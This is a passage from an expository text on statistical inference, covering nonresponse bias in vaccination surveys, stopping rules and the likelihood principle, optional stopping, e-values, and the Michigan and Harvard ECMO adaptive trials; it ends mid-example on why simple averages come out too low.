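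### When more data can replace knowledge of the source

A result from September 2026 seems at first to contradict this. In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner who isn't told the source of each piece of information can always do at least as well as one who is, by collecting more data. The number of extra observations needed is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the average source is from being useless.

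For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. One review in ten comes from an expert who is always right, and the rest come from people who toss a coin. A reader who can recognise the experts needs 22 reviews to have a 95% chance of judging the product correctly. Otherwise, the reader has to rely on the overall share of favourable reviews, which is on average 55% for a good product and 45% for a bad one. The reader then needs about 270 reviews, or 12 times as many, to be equally reliable.

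The second reader succeeds only by knowing what share to expect in each case. Immorlica and colleagues assume that the learner knows the mix of sources, which does not depend on the truth, and that no source tends to point the wrong way. An analyst of the Facebook survey knew that 70% of the weighted responses were "yes", but not what share to expect if 53% of the country was vaccinated. The survey would have given the same result in a country where 70% were vaccinated and everyone was equally likely to respond, or in one where 44% were vaccinated and vaccinated adults were three times as likely to respond. More responses would only have measured the 70% more precisely. If the analyst had known that vaccinated adults were twice as likely to respond, the survey's size would again have been an advantage, as it was for the town's health office.

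### Later tests

Bradley and colleagues studied one country over a few months, but later studies have found similar errors elsewhere. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared the international version of the Facebook survey in India with a survey by the polling firm CVoter. Between May and September 2021, the Facebook survey had a median sample of 25,000 and an average error of 37%, while CVoter's had a median sample of 2,700 and an average error of 14%.

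*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59. The errors ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high, with a median absolute error of 9.8. Of the 29 surveys that differed significantly from the official rate, 24 overestimated it. But seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 underestimated it, so a correction based on the early surveys would have made most of the later ones less accurate.

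Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the identity to the 2024 US presidential election. The data came from the Cooperative Election Study, which picks 60,000 members of an online panel to match a random sample of American adults on traits such as gender and race. Before weighting, the correlation between taking part and voting for Donald Trump was about −0.003 among people who voted, compared with the −0.0045 Meng found for 2016. The study's 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth 19 randomly chosen people for estimating Trump's share, and its 88 in Wyoming were worth 17. Including respondents who did not vote makes both figures lower.

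Chooi also found that Trump's polling error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, grew roughly with the square root of the state's number of voters, as the law of large populations predicts. But the study sampled a similar fraction of voters in every state, so the same pattern would appear whenever the poll understated Trump's share by about the same number of points in large and small states. When Chooi counted only respondents with a record of having voted, the growth differed from a square root by more than the margin of error.

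The bias had barely changed in eight years, so Chooi could correct for it in advance. He put the average correlation from 2016 into the identity and subtracted the implied error from each state's 2024 estimate. The typical error for Trump's share fell from 13 points to 5. The study's own weights, which use the election results, left an error of 9 points. Chooi warns that the correction might work less well in future elections if the correlation shifts, and the direction of an error can change quickly, as it did in the German surveys.

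Without some such assumption, the possible error is very large. Chooi cites a 2024 paper by Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, who allowed for every possible leaning among the people who did not respond to a poll. This raised the poll's error from the reported 3 points or so to about 49. For the Facebook survey, the same reasoning would put the share of vaccinated adults anywhere between 0.07% and 99.97%.

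## Twelve coin tosses and two rules for stopping

The vaccination surveys misled people because of who answered them. Conclusions can also depend on when data collection ends, even if no observation is missing or wrong. Since the 1940s, statisticians have disagreed about whether the stopping rule should affect what we infer from the data.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a coin favours heads. She tosses it twelve times and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. If she had planned twelve tosses, the one-sided p-value is the chance that a fair coin lands heads at least nine times in twelve:

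$$\frac{220+66+12+1}{4096} = 0.073.$$

She might instead have planned to toss until the third tail. A result at least as extreme is then one in which the third tail takes twelve or more tosses to arrive, so the first eleven contain at most two tails:

$$\frac{1+11+55}{2048} = 0.033.$$

At the usual 5% level, the result is significant if she planned to stop at the third tail, but not if she planned to toss twelve times.

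The two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor of four. If $\theta$ is the chance of heads, any particular sequence of nine heads and three tails has probability $\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$. There are 220 such sequences when the number of tosses is fixed at twelve, but only 55 when tossing stops at the third tail, because the last toss must then be a tail.

| | Twelve tosses planned | Tossing until the third tail |
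|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ | $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ |
| One-sided p-value | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Unbiased estimate of the chance of tails | 3/12 = 25% | 2/11 = 18% |

The likelihood under one plan is four times the likelihood under the other at every value of $\theta$, so the 4 cancels when an analyst compares values of $\theta$. Under both plans, the data are 4.8 times as probable if the coin lands heads three-quarters of the time as if it is fair, and any given prior leads to the same posterior. The unbiased estimate, like the p-value, depends on the plan because it takes into account results that did not occur. It has to be right on average over all the results the plan could have produced.

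### The case for ignoring the rule

According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood function contains all the evidence that data provide about a parameter, given the model, and proportional likelihoods provide the same evidence. This implies the stopping rule principle, under which the analyst can treat the sample size as fixed in advance if the decision to stop depended only on the data so far.

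In *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963) told psychologists that the rules for ending data collection are "irrelevant to data interpretation". They thought it entirely proper to collect data until a point is proved or disproved, or until time, money or patience runs out.

Ignoring the stopping rule appeals partly because it seems odd that the same data could be significant or not depending on what the researcher intended. *Who is allowed to cheat?* (Mayo, 2013) recounts a joke in which a statistician phones a researcher to congratulate him on a p-value of 0.048 from 169 observations. An hour later the statistician rings back to apologise. The researcher had intended to sample until the mean was 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the result is no longer significant. Then the statistician learns that the plan had been 169 observations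 all along, and rings again to say that the result is significant after all.

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum offered a proof that the likelihood principle follows from two principles that many non-Bayesians accept. Under the conditionality principle, if chance decides which of two experiments takes place, only the one that took place matters. Under the sufficiency principle, an analyst can discard any detail of the data whose probability, given the rest, does not depend on the parameter. Suppose the researcher had chosen between her two plans by tossing another coin. Because the likelihoods are proportional, an analyst who knows the result can ignore which plan she used. By conditionality, the result also means the same as if she had never considered the other plan, so the evidence is the same under either plan. Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle because it conflicts with controlling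 the chance of being misled. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that the proof is unsound, while Greg Gandenberger published a new one in 2015.

### How repeated looks produce false positives

A researcher who tests her data as they come in, and stops at the first significant result, has several chances to be lucky. If the null hypothesis is true and she looks twice, halfway through and at the end, each look has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. In 1.7% of experiments both do, so the chance of at least one is 8.3%. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the rates for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data:

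| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

With no limit on the number of looks at the data, the chance of eventually getting a significant result when there is no real effect is 100%, because the mean, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed value. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, accept looking early, which is sensible when subjects are scarce, but consider it a mistake to calculate the p-value as if there had been only one look.

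I. J. Good liked to say that a follower of R. A. Fisher can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch and stopping when the results are favorable, like a gambler who leaves while ahead. Mayo once answered that her side forbids this, because it requires researchers to report the error rate of the whole procedure. She said the lesson was surely that Bayesians are allowed to cheat. She also rejects the charge that error rates depend on a researcher's private intentions. The intention determines the stopping rule, but the rule affects which results are possible. Somebody who samples until the mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero can only finish by rejecting the null hypothesis, even if it is true.

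The statistician Peter Armitage had made the same objection at a 1959 meeting, in a discussion published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He accepted that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but considered this a flaw. If a man deliberately stops sampling once his data are far enough from a hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

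George Barnard introduced L. J. Savage to the stopping rule principle in 1952. Savage later recalled that he thought it a scandal at first, but had come to find it hard to believe that anyone resisted it. But by 1959, Barnard had narrowed his claim. He still thought the stopping rule irrelevant when an analyst compares hypotheses that each give the data a definite probability, but relevant when there is only one hypothesis and the question is whether the data agree with it. If someone trying to prove extrasensory perception kept testing until the result was significant at one in ten thousand, Barnard would ignore the success rate and look at how long it took. If it took a long time, he would consider the evidence very weak.

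### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

Armitage asked Savage whether a determined experimenter could mislead a Bayesian in the same way. Savage replied that this was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine. He gave the example of an urn with four balls, either three red and one black or one red and three black. The experimenter draws one ball at a time and puts it back. Each red ball multiplies the odds that the urn is mostly red by 3, and each black ball divides them by 3. To raise the odds from even to at least 10 to 1, the experimenter must at some point have drawn three more red balls than black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of this is 1/27, even if he draws forever.

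The general bound follows from a short argument. Suppose a hypothesis $H$ is true and starts at even odds. Take all the sequences of data after which the odds against $H$ first reach $k$ to 1. Each is at least $k$ times as probable under the alternative as under $H$, so their total probability is too. Their total probability under the alternative cannot exceed 1, so

$$P(\text{odds against } H \text{ ever reach } k \text{ to } 1 \mid H) \le \frac1k.$$

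The bound does not depend on the stopping rule. The alternative can also cover many values of a parameter, as long as the prior over them is proper, meaning it adds up to 1.

The 169 observations show how this differs from a significance test. Suppose the null hypothesis is a mean of exactly zero, each observation has a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for the mean under the alternative is a standard normal distribution. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative, averaged over its prior, divided by their probability under the null. If the mean of $n$ observations is $z$ standard errors from zero, it is

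$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\exp\left(\frac{n z^2}{2(n+1)}\right).$$

With $n = 169$ and $z = 1.96$, the Bayes factor $B$ is 0.52, so the "significant" result favours the null by about 1.9 to 1. To reach a Bayes factor of 20, the mean must be 3.0 standard errors from zero after 10 observations, 3.3 after 169 and 3.9 after 10,000. Because this threshold rises with the sample size, at most one experimenter in 20 ever reaches it when the null is true.

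The bound applies to the null as a whole, and Savage admitted that it can fail for particular values within it. If a mean is very slightly negative, a persistent experimenter is almost sure to convince a Bayesian at some point that it is positive. Savage thought this acceptable because the Bayesian had been confident from the start that the mean was not so close to zero, and the chance of being misled, averaged over the prior, stays small.

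David Cox objected that such a prior partly prejudges the issue. If a huge sample gives a tiny mean, the choice is between exactly zero and a narrow band beside it, to which the prior gives almost no probability. Good suggested a prior that rises steeply towards zero for very large experiments. Savage agreed that the usual priors often fit badly, but he did not think this justified a method incompatible with every prior.

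*Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) gives the general conditions under which nobody can design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a hypothesis. Such an experiment is impossible if the probability before the experiment equals the average of the possible probabilities afterwards. Prisoner a's naive reasoning violated this equality. The equality holds if probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up to the probability of the whole even when the list is infinite.

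Some Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finite lists, and then it can fail. Suppose $H$ starts at even odds. If $H$ is false, somebody picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If $H$ is true, they are equally likely to pick any whole number, so each has probability zero. Whichever number comes up had a positive probability if $H$ is false and zero probability if $H$ is true, so the posterior probability of $H$ is zero. The observer knows this beforehand and still starts at even odds. Kadane and colleagues point out that such a person might pay to avoid seeing free data. Goldstein (2001) analyses the paradox further in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*.

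Improper priors, which add up to infinity, cause the same trouble in practice. With a flat prior over every possible mean, the Bayesian 95% interval is the same as the ordinary confidence interval, so an experimenter can always make it exclude zero by sampling long enough. James Berger and Robert Wolpert conceded this in their 1988 book on the likelihood principle, but said that the Bayesian is misled only from a frequentist viewpoint. Mayo calls their concession striking. A flat prior gives no probability to a mean of exactly zero, so a Bayesian who really believes it learns little when the interval excludes zero, but few people who use flat priors really believe them.

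### Default priors

de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, extend this worry to the default priors that software supplies for common tests. They were replying to Jeffrey Rouder, who had argued in 2014 that Bayesians can stop whenever they like. Rouder simulated 40,000 experiments, half with no effect and half with an effect drawn from the prior, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The odds meant what they should. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other.

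De Heide and Grünwald accept this but ask what happens if the real effect has one particular size instead of being drawn from the prior. Their example is a fertiliser that raises the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. With a fixed sample, the reported odds were only slightly off. With optional stopping, they were far too high in experiments that stopped early.

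The Bayes factor formula above shows why. Suppose the real effect is 0.3 standard deviations. After 25 observations, a Bayes factor of 10 is about 12 times as likely with this effect as with none, so it is about right. After five observations, a Bayes factor of 10 is only 2.6 times as likely with the effect as with none. The prior puts much of its weight on larger effects, which would show up early, so the Bayes factor overstates the evidence from an early run of luck. A researcher who plans 25 observations avoids most of this error, but one who stops as soon as the odds reach 10 to 1 often stops early, when the Bayes factor is most exaggerated.

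Some default priors depend on the design. A standard choice for coin tosses, the prior proposed by Harold Jeffreys, changes with the stopping rule. For the nine heads and three tails, it gives a posterior mean for $\theta$ of 73% if the plan was twelve tosses and 76% if it was to stop at the third tail. This difference breaks the stopping rule principle. The prior for stopping at the third tail is also improper, so the Bayes factor against a fair coin is undefined. In a fertiliser experiment, a common prior for regression depends on the levels applied. If a researcher plans 40 pots and looks at the results after 23, it is unclear which design the prior should reflect.

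A subjective Bayesian can reply that this is an argument against using priors that nobody believes. De Heide and Grünwald agree that someone who would bet on her prior has no problem. With a fixed number of tosses, the Jeffreys prior makes it ten times as likely that a coin's chance of heads is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as that it is within 0.01 of one half. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use the prior whether they would bet at those odds, and most refused.

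Rouder replied to earlier critics that they were judging Bayesian methods by frequentist standards. Evidence also suggests that one popular default, the Bayesian t-test, works well even by those standards. In 2017, Schönbrodt and colleagues simulated this test, stopping once they had at least 20 observations and odds of 7 to 1 either way. It missed effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more less than 4% of the time, and needed considerably fewer observations than an ordinary t-test with the same error rates. De Heide and Grünwald attribute part of this success to the prior on the unknown spread of the data, which they exempt from their criticism.

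*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) proved that with this prior the odds stay correct whatever the true spread, provided the stopping rule does not depend on the units of measurement. "Stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20" meets this condition, but "stop when the sum of squares reaches 20" does not, because it would end the experiment at a different point if the data were in centimetres rather than metres. No such prior exists for the size of the effect, so users of default priors still have reason to set a minimum sample size to guard against the early exaggeration.

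### Stopping rules that are themselves evidence

The likelihoods for the coin were proportional because the decision to stop depended on $\theta$ only through the tosses already made. Let $c(x_1,\dots,x_i)$ be the chance of continuing after seeing $x_1,\dots,x_i$. The probability of observing exactly $n$ results is

$$c(\emptyset)\,p(x_1\mid\theta)\;c(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1,\theta)\cdots\bigl[1-c(x_1,\dots,x_n)\bigr].$$

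None of the $c$ factors contains $\theta$, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. In 1961, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer called stopping rules of this sort non-informative. Such rules can also depend on budgets, time and many other things, as *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) notes. The same cancellation argument covers designs that use earlier results to choose each patient's treatment.

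A stopping rule can be informative for one person and not for another, as with the town's clinic register. Gandenberger (2017), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, imagines a company scientist called Mammona, who stops testing a drug when the results look good or the money runs out. The rule is non-informative for her, but it could be informative for a regulator who suspects that she ran an unreported pilot study and would have risked such a rule only if the pilot had gone badly.

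Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that the researcher would choose this rule if the drug is no better than the existing treatment, and a 20% chance if it is better. Learning the rule then divides the odds that the drug is better by 3. If the reported results favour the drug by 4.8 to 1, the results and the choice of rule together favour it by 1.6 to 1. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) has a similar example, and concludes that the cases that worry frequentists may often be ones that should worry Bayesians. Gandenberger, more cautiously, argues that a rule is not informative just because it favours one side, and that any rule can be informative if it hints that somebody has withheld data.

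### Before the experiment and after it

Even a non-informative stopping rule affects how good an experiment is. Suppose the existing treatment cures half of patients, and a new drug cures either half or three-quarters. The regulator starts with even odds that the new drug is better and approves it if those odds reach 4 to 1, because approving a useless drug does four times as much harm as approving a better one does good. Each recovery multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure halves them. Charis, a more public-spirited scientist in Gandenberger's example, always treats a fixed number of patients, here twelve. Mammona stops as soon as the odds reach 4 to 1, or after twelve patients if they never do.

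| | Charis | Mammona |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval if the drug is no better | 7% | 15% |
| Chance of approval if the drug is better | 65% | 73% |
| Average benefit (better drug approved = 1, useless drug approved = −4) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Mammona's chance of getting a useless drug approved is double Charis's, though still below the 25% bound. But if both trials end with nine recoveries in twelve patients, the odds are 4.8 to 1 in each, so a regulator who cares only about this drug should treat the two trials alike.

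Backe (1999), in *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments*, describes the difference in terms of reliability, or how well a planned procedure can be expected to discriminate between hypotheses. Bayesians can care about reliability without giving up the likelihood principle, and he argues that some optional stopping plans are unacceptable to both camps. Daniel Steel argued in 2003 that the stopping rule can also matter after the data are in, if a Bayesian measures support in a certain way, such as by subtracting the probability of the data under one hypothesis from their probability under the other. When a 3/4 chance of heads is compared with a fair coin, this difference is 0.20 if twelve tosses were planned and 0.05 if tossing was to stop at the third tail. Steel acknowledged that measures sensitive to the stopping rule require giving up two other principles that Bayesians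 find useful. The example suggests another drawback, because the difference also shrinks when somebody records the exact order of the tosses, even though the order has nothing to do with the coin's bias.

Gandenberger leaves the posterior unchanged and argues that the stopping rule matters because of the regulator's incentives. If regulators treated both designs alike, companies would learn to use Mammona's. A regulator who announces a policy in advance may therefore do best to set a higher bar for her design or refuse it. This is worthwhile here because her design raises the chance of approving a useless drug by 7.3 percentage points and the chance of approving a better one by 7.8, and approving a useless drug counts four times as heavily. The policy must be binding, because once Mammona's results are in, they are as good as identical results from Charis, and the regulator will be tempted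 to accept them.

This explains much, but not all, of the intuition behind the error-rate objection. Gandenberger imagines the last survivor of an apocalypse, who is ill and finds the drug with a report of Mammona's trial. No future scientist will respond to her decision, so she should ignore the stopping rule. He accepts that some people will still feel she should hesitate, but thinks the feeling is unreliable.

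### E-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence that keeps its error guarantee under optional stopping without needing a prior that anyone believes. It is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the result of a bet against the null at fair odds. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each toss of the coin, in such a way that heads multiplies her money by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. If the coin is fair, she neither gains nor loses on average. After nine heads and three tails, she has

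$$1.5^9 \times 0.5^3 = 4.8,$$

and this is her e-value whether she planned twelve tosses or meant to stop at the third tail. It equals the likelihood ratio from before, because these stakes are the best ones for a coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the coin is fair, the chance that such a gambler's money ever reaches £$k$ is at most $1/k$. She can therefore look after every toss, reject the null if she reaches £20, and keep her false-positive rate at or below 5%. She can also carry on after a disappointing result. If another twelve tosses gave nine more heads, her money would grow to £23, enough to reject the null. She must set each bet before the toss, but she can base it on earlier results. A second laboratory can continue the experiment by multiplying the first laboratory's total by its own e-value.

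This freedom makes the test less sensitive. Converting the 4.8 to a p-value gives 1/4.8, or 0.21, compared with 0.073 and 0.033 from the ordinary calculations. If the coin lands heads three-quarters of the time, a test planned for exactly twelve tosses rejects the null 39% of the time, while the gambler reaches £20 within twelve tosses only 21% of the time. She can keep tossing after that, but the planned test would lose its guarantee if it continued.

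When the null hypothesis fixes the probability of every outcome, as a fair coin does, every Bayes factor with a proper, pre-specified prior is an e-value. Many null hypotheses leave some probabilities unspecified. For example, the null hypothesis may be that a drug has no effect on an unknown recovery rate. An e-value must then average at most 1 for every possible rate, whereas a Bayes factor usually does so only on average over the prior. In *Safe Testing* (2024), Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen showed how to construct e-values for such cases that grow as fast as possible when the alternative is true. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf proved in 2025 that an optimal e-value of this kind exists for any null hypothesis tested against a single alternative.

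## A trial of newborn life support with one patient in the control group

In an adaptive trial, researchers can use early results to choose each new patient's treatment and to decide when to stop. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reported one of the first adaptive trials in medicine, carried out at the University of Michigan on newborns whose lungs were failing.

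The new treatment was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). A pump draws blood out of the baby, passes it through a membrane that adds oxygen, and returns it, so the lungs can rest. In earlier work without a control group, 28 of 40 dying babies who weighed more than 2 kg had survived with ECMO. The doctors expected at least 80% of such babies to die under conventional care (a ventilator and drugs). They felt obliged to run a randomised trial, but did not want to give half the babies a treatment they expected to fail.

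### How the urn worked

The doctors assigned treatments by a method called "randomized play-the-winner", which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, someone draws a ball at random, gives that treatment and puts the ball back. If a baby survives on ECMO or dies under conventional care, the urn gains an ECMO ball. If a baby dies on ECMO or survives under conventional care, it gains a conventional ball. The doctors had decided in advance to stop randomising once they had added ten balls of one kind, and then to use only the treatment that was doing better.

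| Baby | Balls in the urn (ECMO : conventional) | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% | ECMO | Lived |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% | ECMO | Lived |
| 4 to 10 | 4 : 1, rising to 10 : 1 | 80%, rising to 91% | ECMO | All lived |
| 11 and 12 | No draw | 100% | ECMO | Both lived |

The naive inference compares a survival rate of 100% with a rate of 0% that is based on one baby, the only one to receive conventional care. Critics noted that this baby was the most severely ill in the trial. "Lived" means only that the baby left hospital. Three of the eleven survivors died later, one of them after a brain haemorrhage during ECMO.

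This urn could easily produce such a lopsided trial. If ECMO always worked and conventional care always failed, it would give conventional care to two of ten babies on average, and to one or none in 36% of trials. Starting with three balls of each kind would have cut that chance to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that, in retrospect, they should have started with two or three pairs of balls.

### Five p-values from twelve babies

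The simplest way to calculate a p-value is to hold the group sizes fixed at eleven and one, and the number of deaths at one. If the treatments are equally good, the same baby would have died under either, and each of the twelve was equally likely to be the one in the control group. The p-value is then the chance that the baby who died was the control, which is 1/12, or 0.083.

But the urn did not give each baby the same chance of conventional care. In 1988 the statistician L. J. Wei kept the outcomes fixed, with only the second baby dying, and considered every set of assignments the urn could have produced. In two of these sets, all eleven survivors received ECMO. Either the second baby alone received conventional care (probability 1/26) or nobody did (probability 1/78), which gives a total probability of 0.051.

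Begg (1990), in *On inferences from Wei's biased coin design for clinical trials*, showed how much the answer depends on the reference set.

| p-value | How the babies got their treatments | What stays fixed in the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Complete randomisation | Wei's comparison figure for ignoring the urn |
| 0.051 | Urn | The order of the outcomes |
| 0.083 | Complete randomisation | One death and one control |
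| 0.28 | Urn | One death and one control |
| 0.62 | Urn | The order of the outcomes, and one control |

The probability of 0.62 is high because a trial with this urn seldom ends with a single control unless that control died. A control who survived would have added another conventional-care ball to the urn, making further controls more likely. Among trials in which exactly one baby received conventional care and the second baby was bound to die, the second baby would have been the control 62% of the time.

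Holding the group sizes fixed discards evidence, since the ECMO group grew partly because its babies lived. Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990) found in *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules* that exact methods perform much better in small and moderate trials when they let the group sizes vary. This is a reason to prefer the p-value of 0.051 to 0.28 or 0.62. But 0.051 is also the lowest p-value that Wei's test could have given for these outcomes, so the test could not have reached the 5% level even though every survivor was on ECMO.

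All five figures are based on twelve babies, but the urn assigned only ten of them. If the analysis includes only those ten, the 1/12 becomes 1/10 and the 0.051 becomes 0.064.

Bartlett and colleagues designed the trial to pick the better treatment at least 95% of the time if the survival rates were far enough apart. James Ware and Michael Epstein objected in 1985 that the trial would declare ECMO superior half the time if the treatments were equally good. Berry replied in his *Comment* (1989) that this 50% error rate is a property of the trial's plan and does not depend on the data. It would be the same if the two groups had been of equal size, with everybody in one surviving and everybody in the other dying.

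### The urn cancels out of the likelihood

Let $p_E$ and $p_C$ be the chances of survival with ECMO and with conventional care. The probability of what happened to the ten randomised babies is

$$\tfrac12\,p_E \times \tfrac13\,(1-p_C)\times\tfrac34\,p_E\times\tfrac45\,p_E\times\cdots\times\tfrac{10}{11}\,p_E = \tfrac{1}{22}\,p_E^{9}\,(1-p_C).$$

The fractions come from the urn, whose contents depended only on outcomes the doctors had already seen, so they cancel, as the stopping rule did for the coin. The assignment is therefore ignorable, and a Bayesian can analyse the ten babies as if the doctors had always planned to give nine of them ECMO. Lin and Wei agree in their *Comment* (1989), but find it less clear how a frequentist should analyse such data.

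Royall did the Bayesian calculation in his *Comment* (1989), using a prior that gave a probability of one-third each to ECMO being better, equal and worse. The results from the ten babies raised the probability that ECMO was better to 90% and lowered the probability that it was worse to 1%.

One death is weak evidence about conventional care, however. The factor $(1-p_C)$ is only twice as large if no babies survive it as if half do. The doctors' beliefs about conventional care came mostly from past patients. Bartlett and colleagues reported that over 90% of babies meeting their criteria had died at their hospital before it used ECMO, but they did not publish the records.

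### The Harvard trial

In *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, Ware (1989) reports that he and his medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals thought the Michigan results did not justify routine use of ECMO, which is invasive and might cause brain haemorrhages. In their own records for 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 babies with a severe form of the condition had died under conventional care, so they too expected a large difference.

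They randomised babies in blocks of four, two to each treatment, until either treatment had four deaths. All later babies would receive the other treatment, until it also had four deaths or enough survivors to establish that it was better. The fourth death under conventional care came with the nineteenth baby. By then, 6 of 10 babies had survived with conventional care and 9 of 9 with ECMO. The method that gave a p-value of 1/12 for Michigan gives 0.054 for these results. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 lived.

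Sixty per cent of the control babies survived, although historical records had suggested that only 15% would. Ware acknowledges that selection affected that figure, because the researchers had searched the records for a subgroup with high mortality. The groups were so small that the difference could still be due to chance. But anyone who had used a similar historical figure in place of the control data missing from the Michigan trial might have greatly exaggerated the benefit of ECMO.

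Ware analyzed all 39 babies together and found a significant advantage for ECMO. His 95% lower limit for the difference in survival was 13 percentage points. Lin and Wei recalculated it with an exact method that accounted for the design and got 3.5 points. They also simulated the design to check Ware's type of interval. In one case, the lower end of a nominal 95% interval was below the true difference only 89% of the time, when it should have been about 97.5%.

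Combining the babies also assumes that the later ones were comparable with the earlier ones. The likelihood for the whole trial uses the same survival chances throughout, and ignorability does not guarantee that they stayed the same. Armitage and Coad's *Comment* (1989) points out that the later babies seem to have been at higher risk, so the change probably counted against ECMO. It could as easily have favoured ECMO, and the results would then have been very hard to interpret.

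The sharpest criticism concerned consent. The trial used a procedure called randomised consent, as the Michigan team had, in which doctors asked for permission only from parents whose babies were assigned to ECMO. The other parents did not learn that there was an alternative or that their babies had been randomly assigned not to receive it. Ware argued that telling them would have added to their distress without offering a benefit, since his hospitals were not prepared to use ECMO for this condition outside the trial. Royall thought doctors should at least have told these parents after the assignment. Berry asked how it could be ethical to withhold potentially life-saving information from people who could use it.

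According to slides by Robert Truog, the two treatments were given on different floors. The neonatologists who gave conventional care opposed ECMO, and the anaesthetists and surgeons who gave ECMO favoured it. If this is right, the trial compared two teams as well as two treatments.

### What each critic would have had doctors do

Berry would not have run the Harvard trial. He would have given parents all the available information and let them choose, expecting most or all to choose ECMO. He would then have compared the results with those of past patients, adjusting for how ill each baby was. In the long run, he wanted public registries of patients to replace randomised trials for life-threatening conditions. Ware replied, in his *Rejoinder* (1989), that clinicians often obtain excellent results in uncontrolled studies of treatments that later prove no better than the standard ones. He thought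 this might be because clinicians can pick patients with good prospects even when they can't say how. A registry would not record such judgements, so treatment assignment would be informative for anyone analysing it.

Royall also thought that no baby should have entered the Harvard control group. Ware had justified ending randomisation with a Bayesian calculation which, after the 19 babies, gave an 89% chance that ECMO was better. Royall applied the same prior to the Michigan babies and got 90%, so by Ware's reasoning it was already too late to randomise the first baby at Harvard. Ware replied that treatment for hundreds or thousands of future babies should not rest on so little evidence. This is a reasonable point about the Michigan data, but it also weakens the calculation he had used to justify stopping.

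Kass and Greenhouse, in their *Comment* (1989), proposed that doctors may randomise, before and during a trial, as long as a "cautious reasonable skeptic" would not state a preference for either treatment. They represented the sceptic with a prior centred on no difference, which gave the 13 historical babies some weight, but less than babies in the trial. Assuming the trial had been ethical to begin with, they found that the results from the 19 babies raised the probability that ECMO was better from 50% to about 95%, which they judged was probably enough to stop randomising. For treatments that might bring great benefits, they thought careful study of past records could often persuade the sceptic without a trial.

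Begg would have continued to randomise. In his *Comment* (1989), he called 19 patients too small a sample to be a precedent for important trials. He admitted that he would choose ECMO for his own child, but said that he would do the same if only 7 of 9 babies had survived with it and 6 of 10 without it. If everybody could choose this way, he argued, medicine would lose the basis of its best research. When ten babies had entered the second phase at Harvard, Ware's group asked two neonatal experts and two biostatisticians to review the trial. All four advised resuming randomisation, but the group declined.

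Lin and Wei still favoured adaptive designs for new treatments that might bring great benefits, but they wanted a better start than the Michigan trial had. They suggested randomising two balanced blocks of four patients, then setting up an urn to reflect those eight results. According to the review *The use of response-adaptive designs in clinical trials*, doctors have made very little use of such designs.

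*The Parachute Problem* reports the philosopher John Worrall's view that whether the later trials were ethical depends on whether the evidence was already sufficient, which depends on one's theory of evidence. Berry and Begg are an example, since both thought ECMO was probably better but disagreed about how much more doctors needed to know. A later British trial had the large control group that the American trials lacked. In 1996 the UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group reported that 30 of 93 babies assigned to ECMO had died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care. ECMO was better, though by much less than the Michigan figures suggested.

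### Why simple averages come out too low

Suppose a treatment works half the time. A doctor tries it once, and tries it a second time only if the first attempt succeeded.

| Results | Probability | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 0% |
| Success, then failure | 1/4 | 50% |
| Success, then success | 1/4 | 100% |

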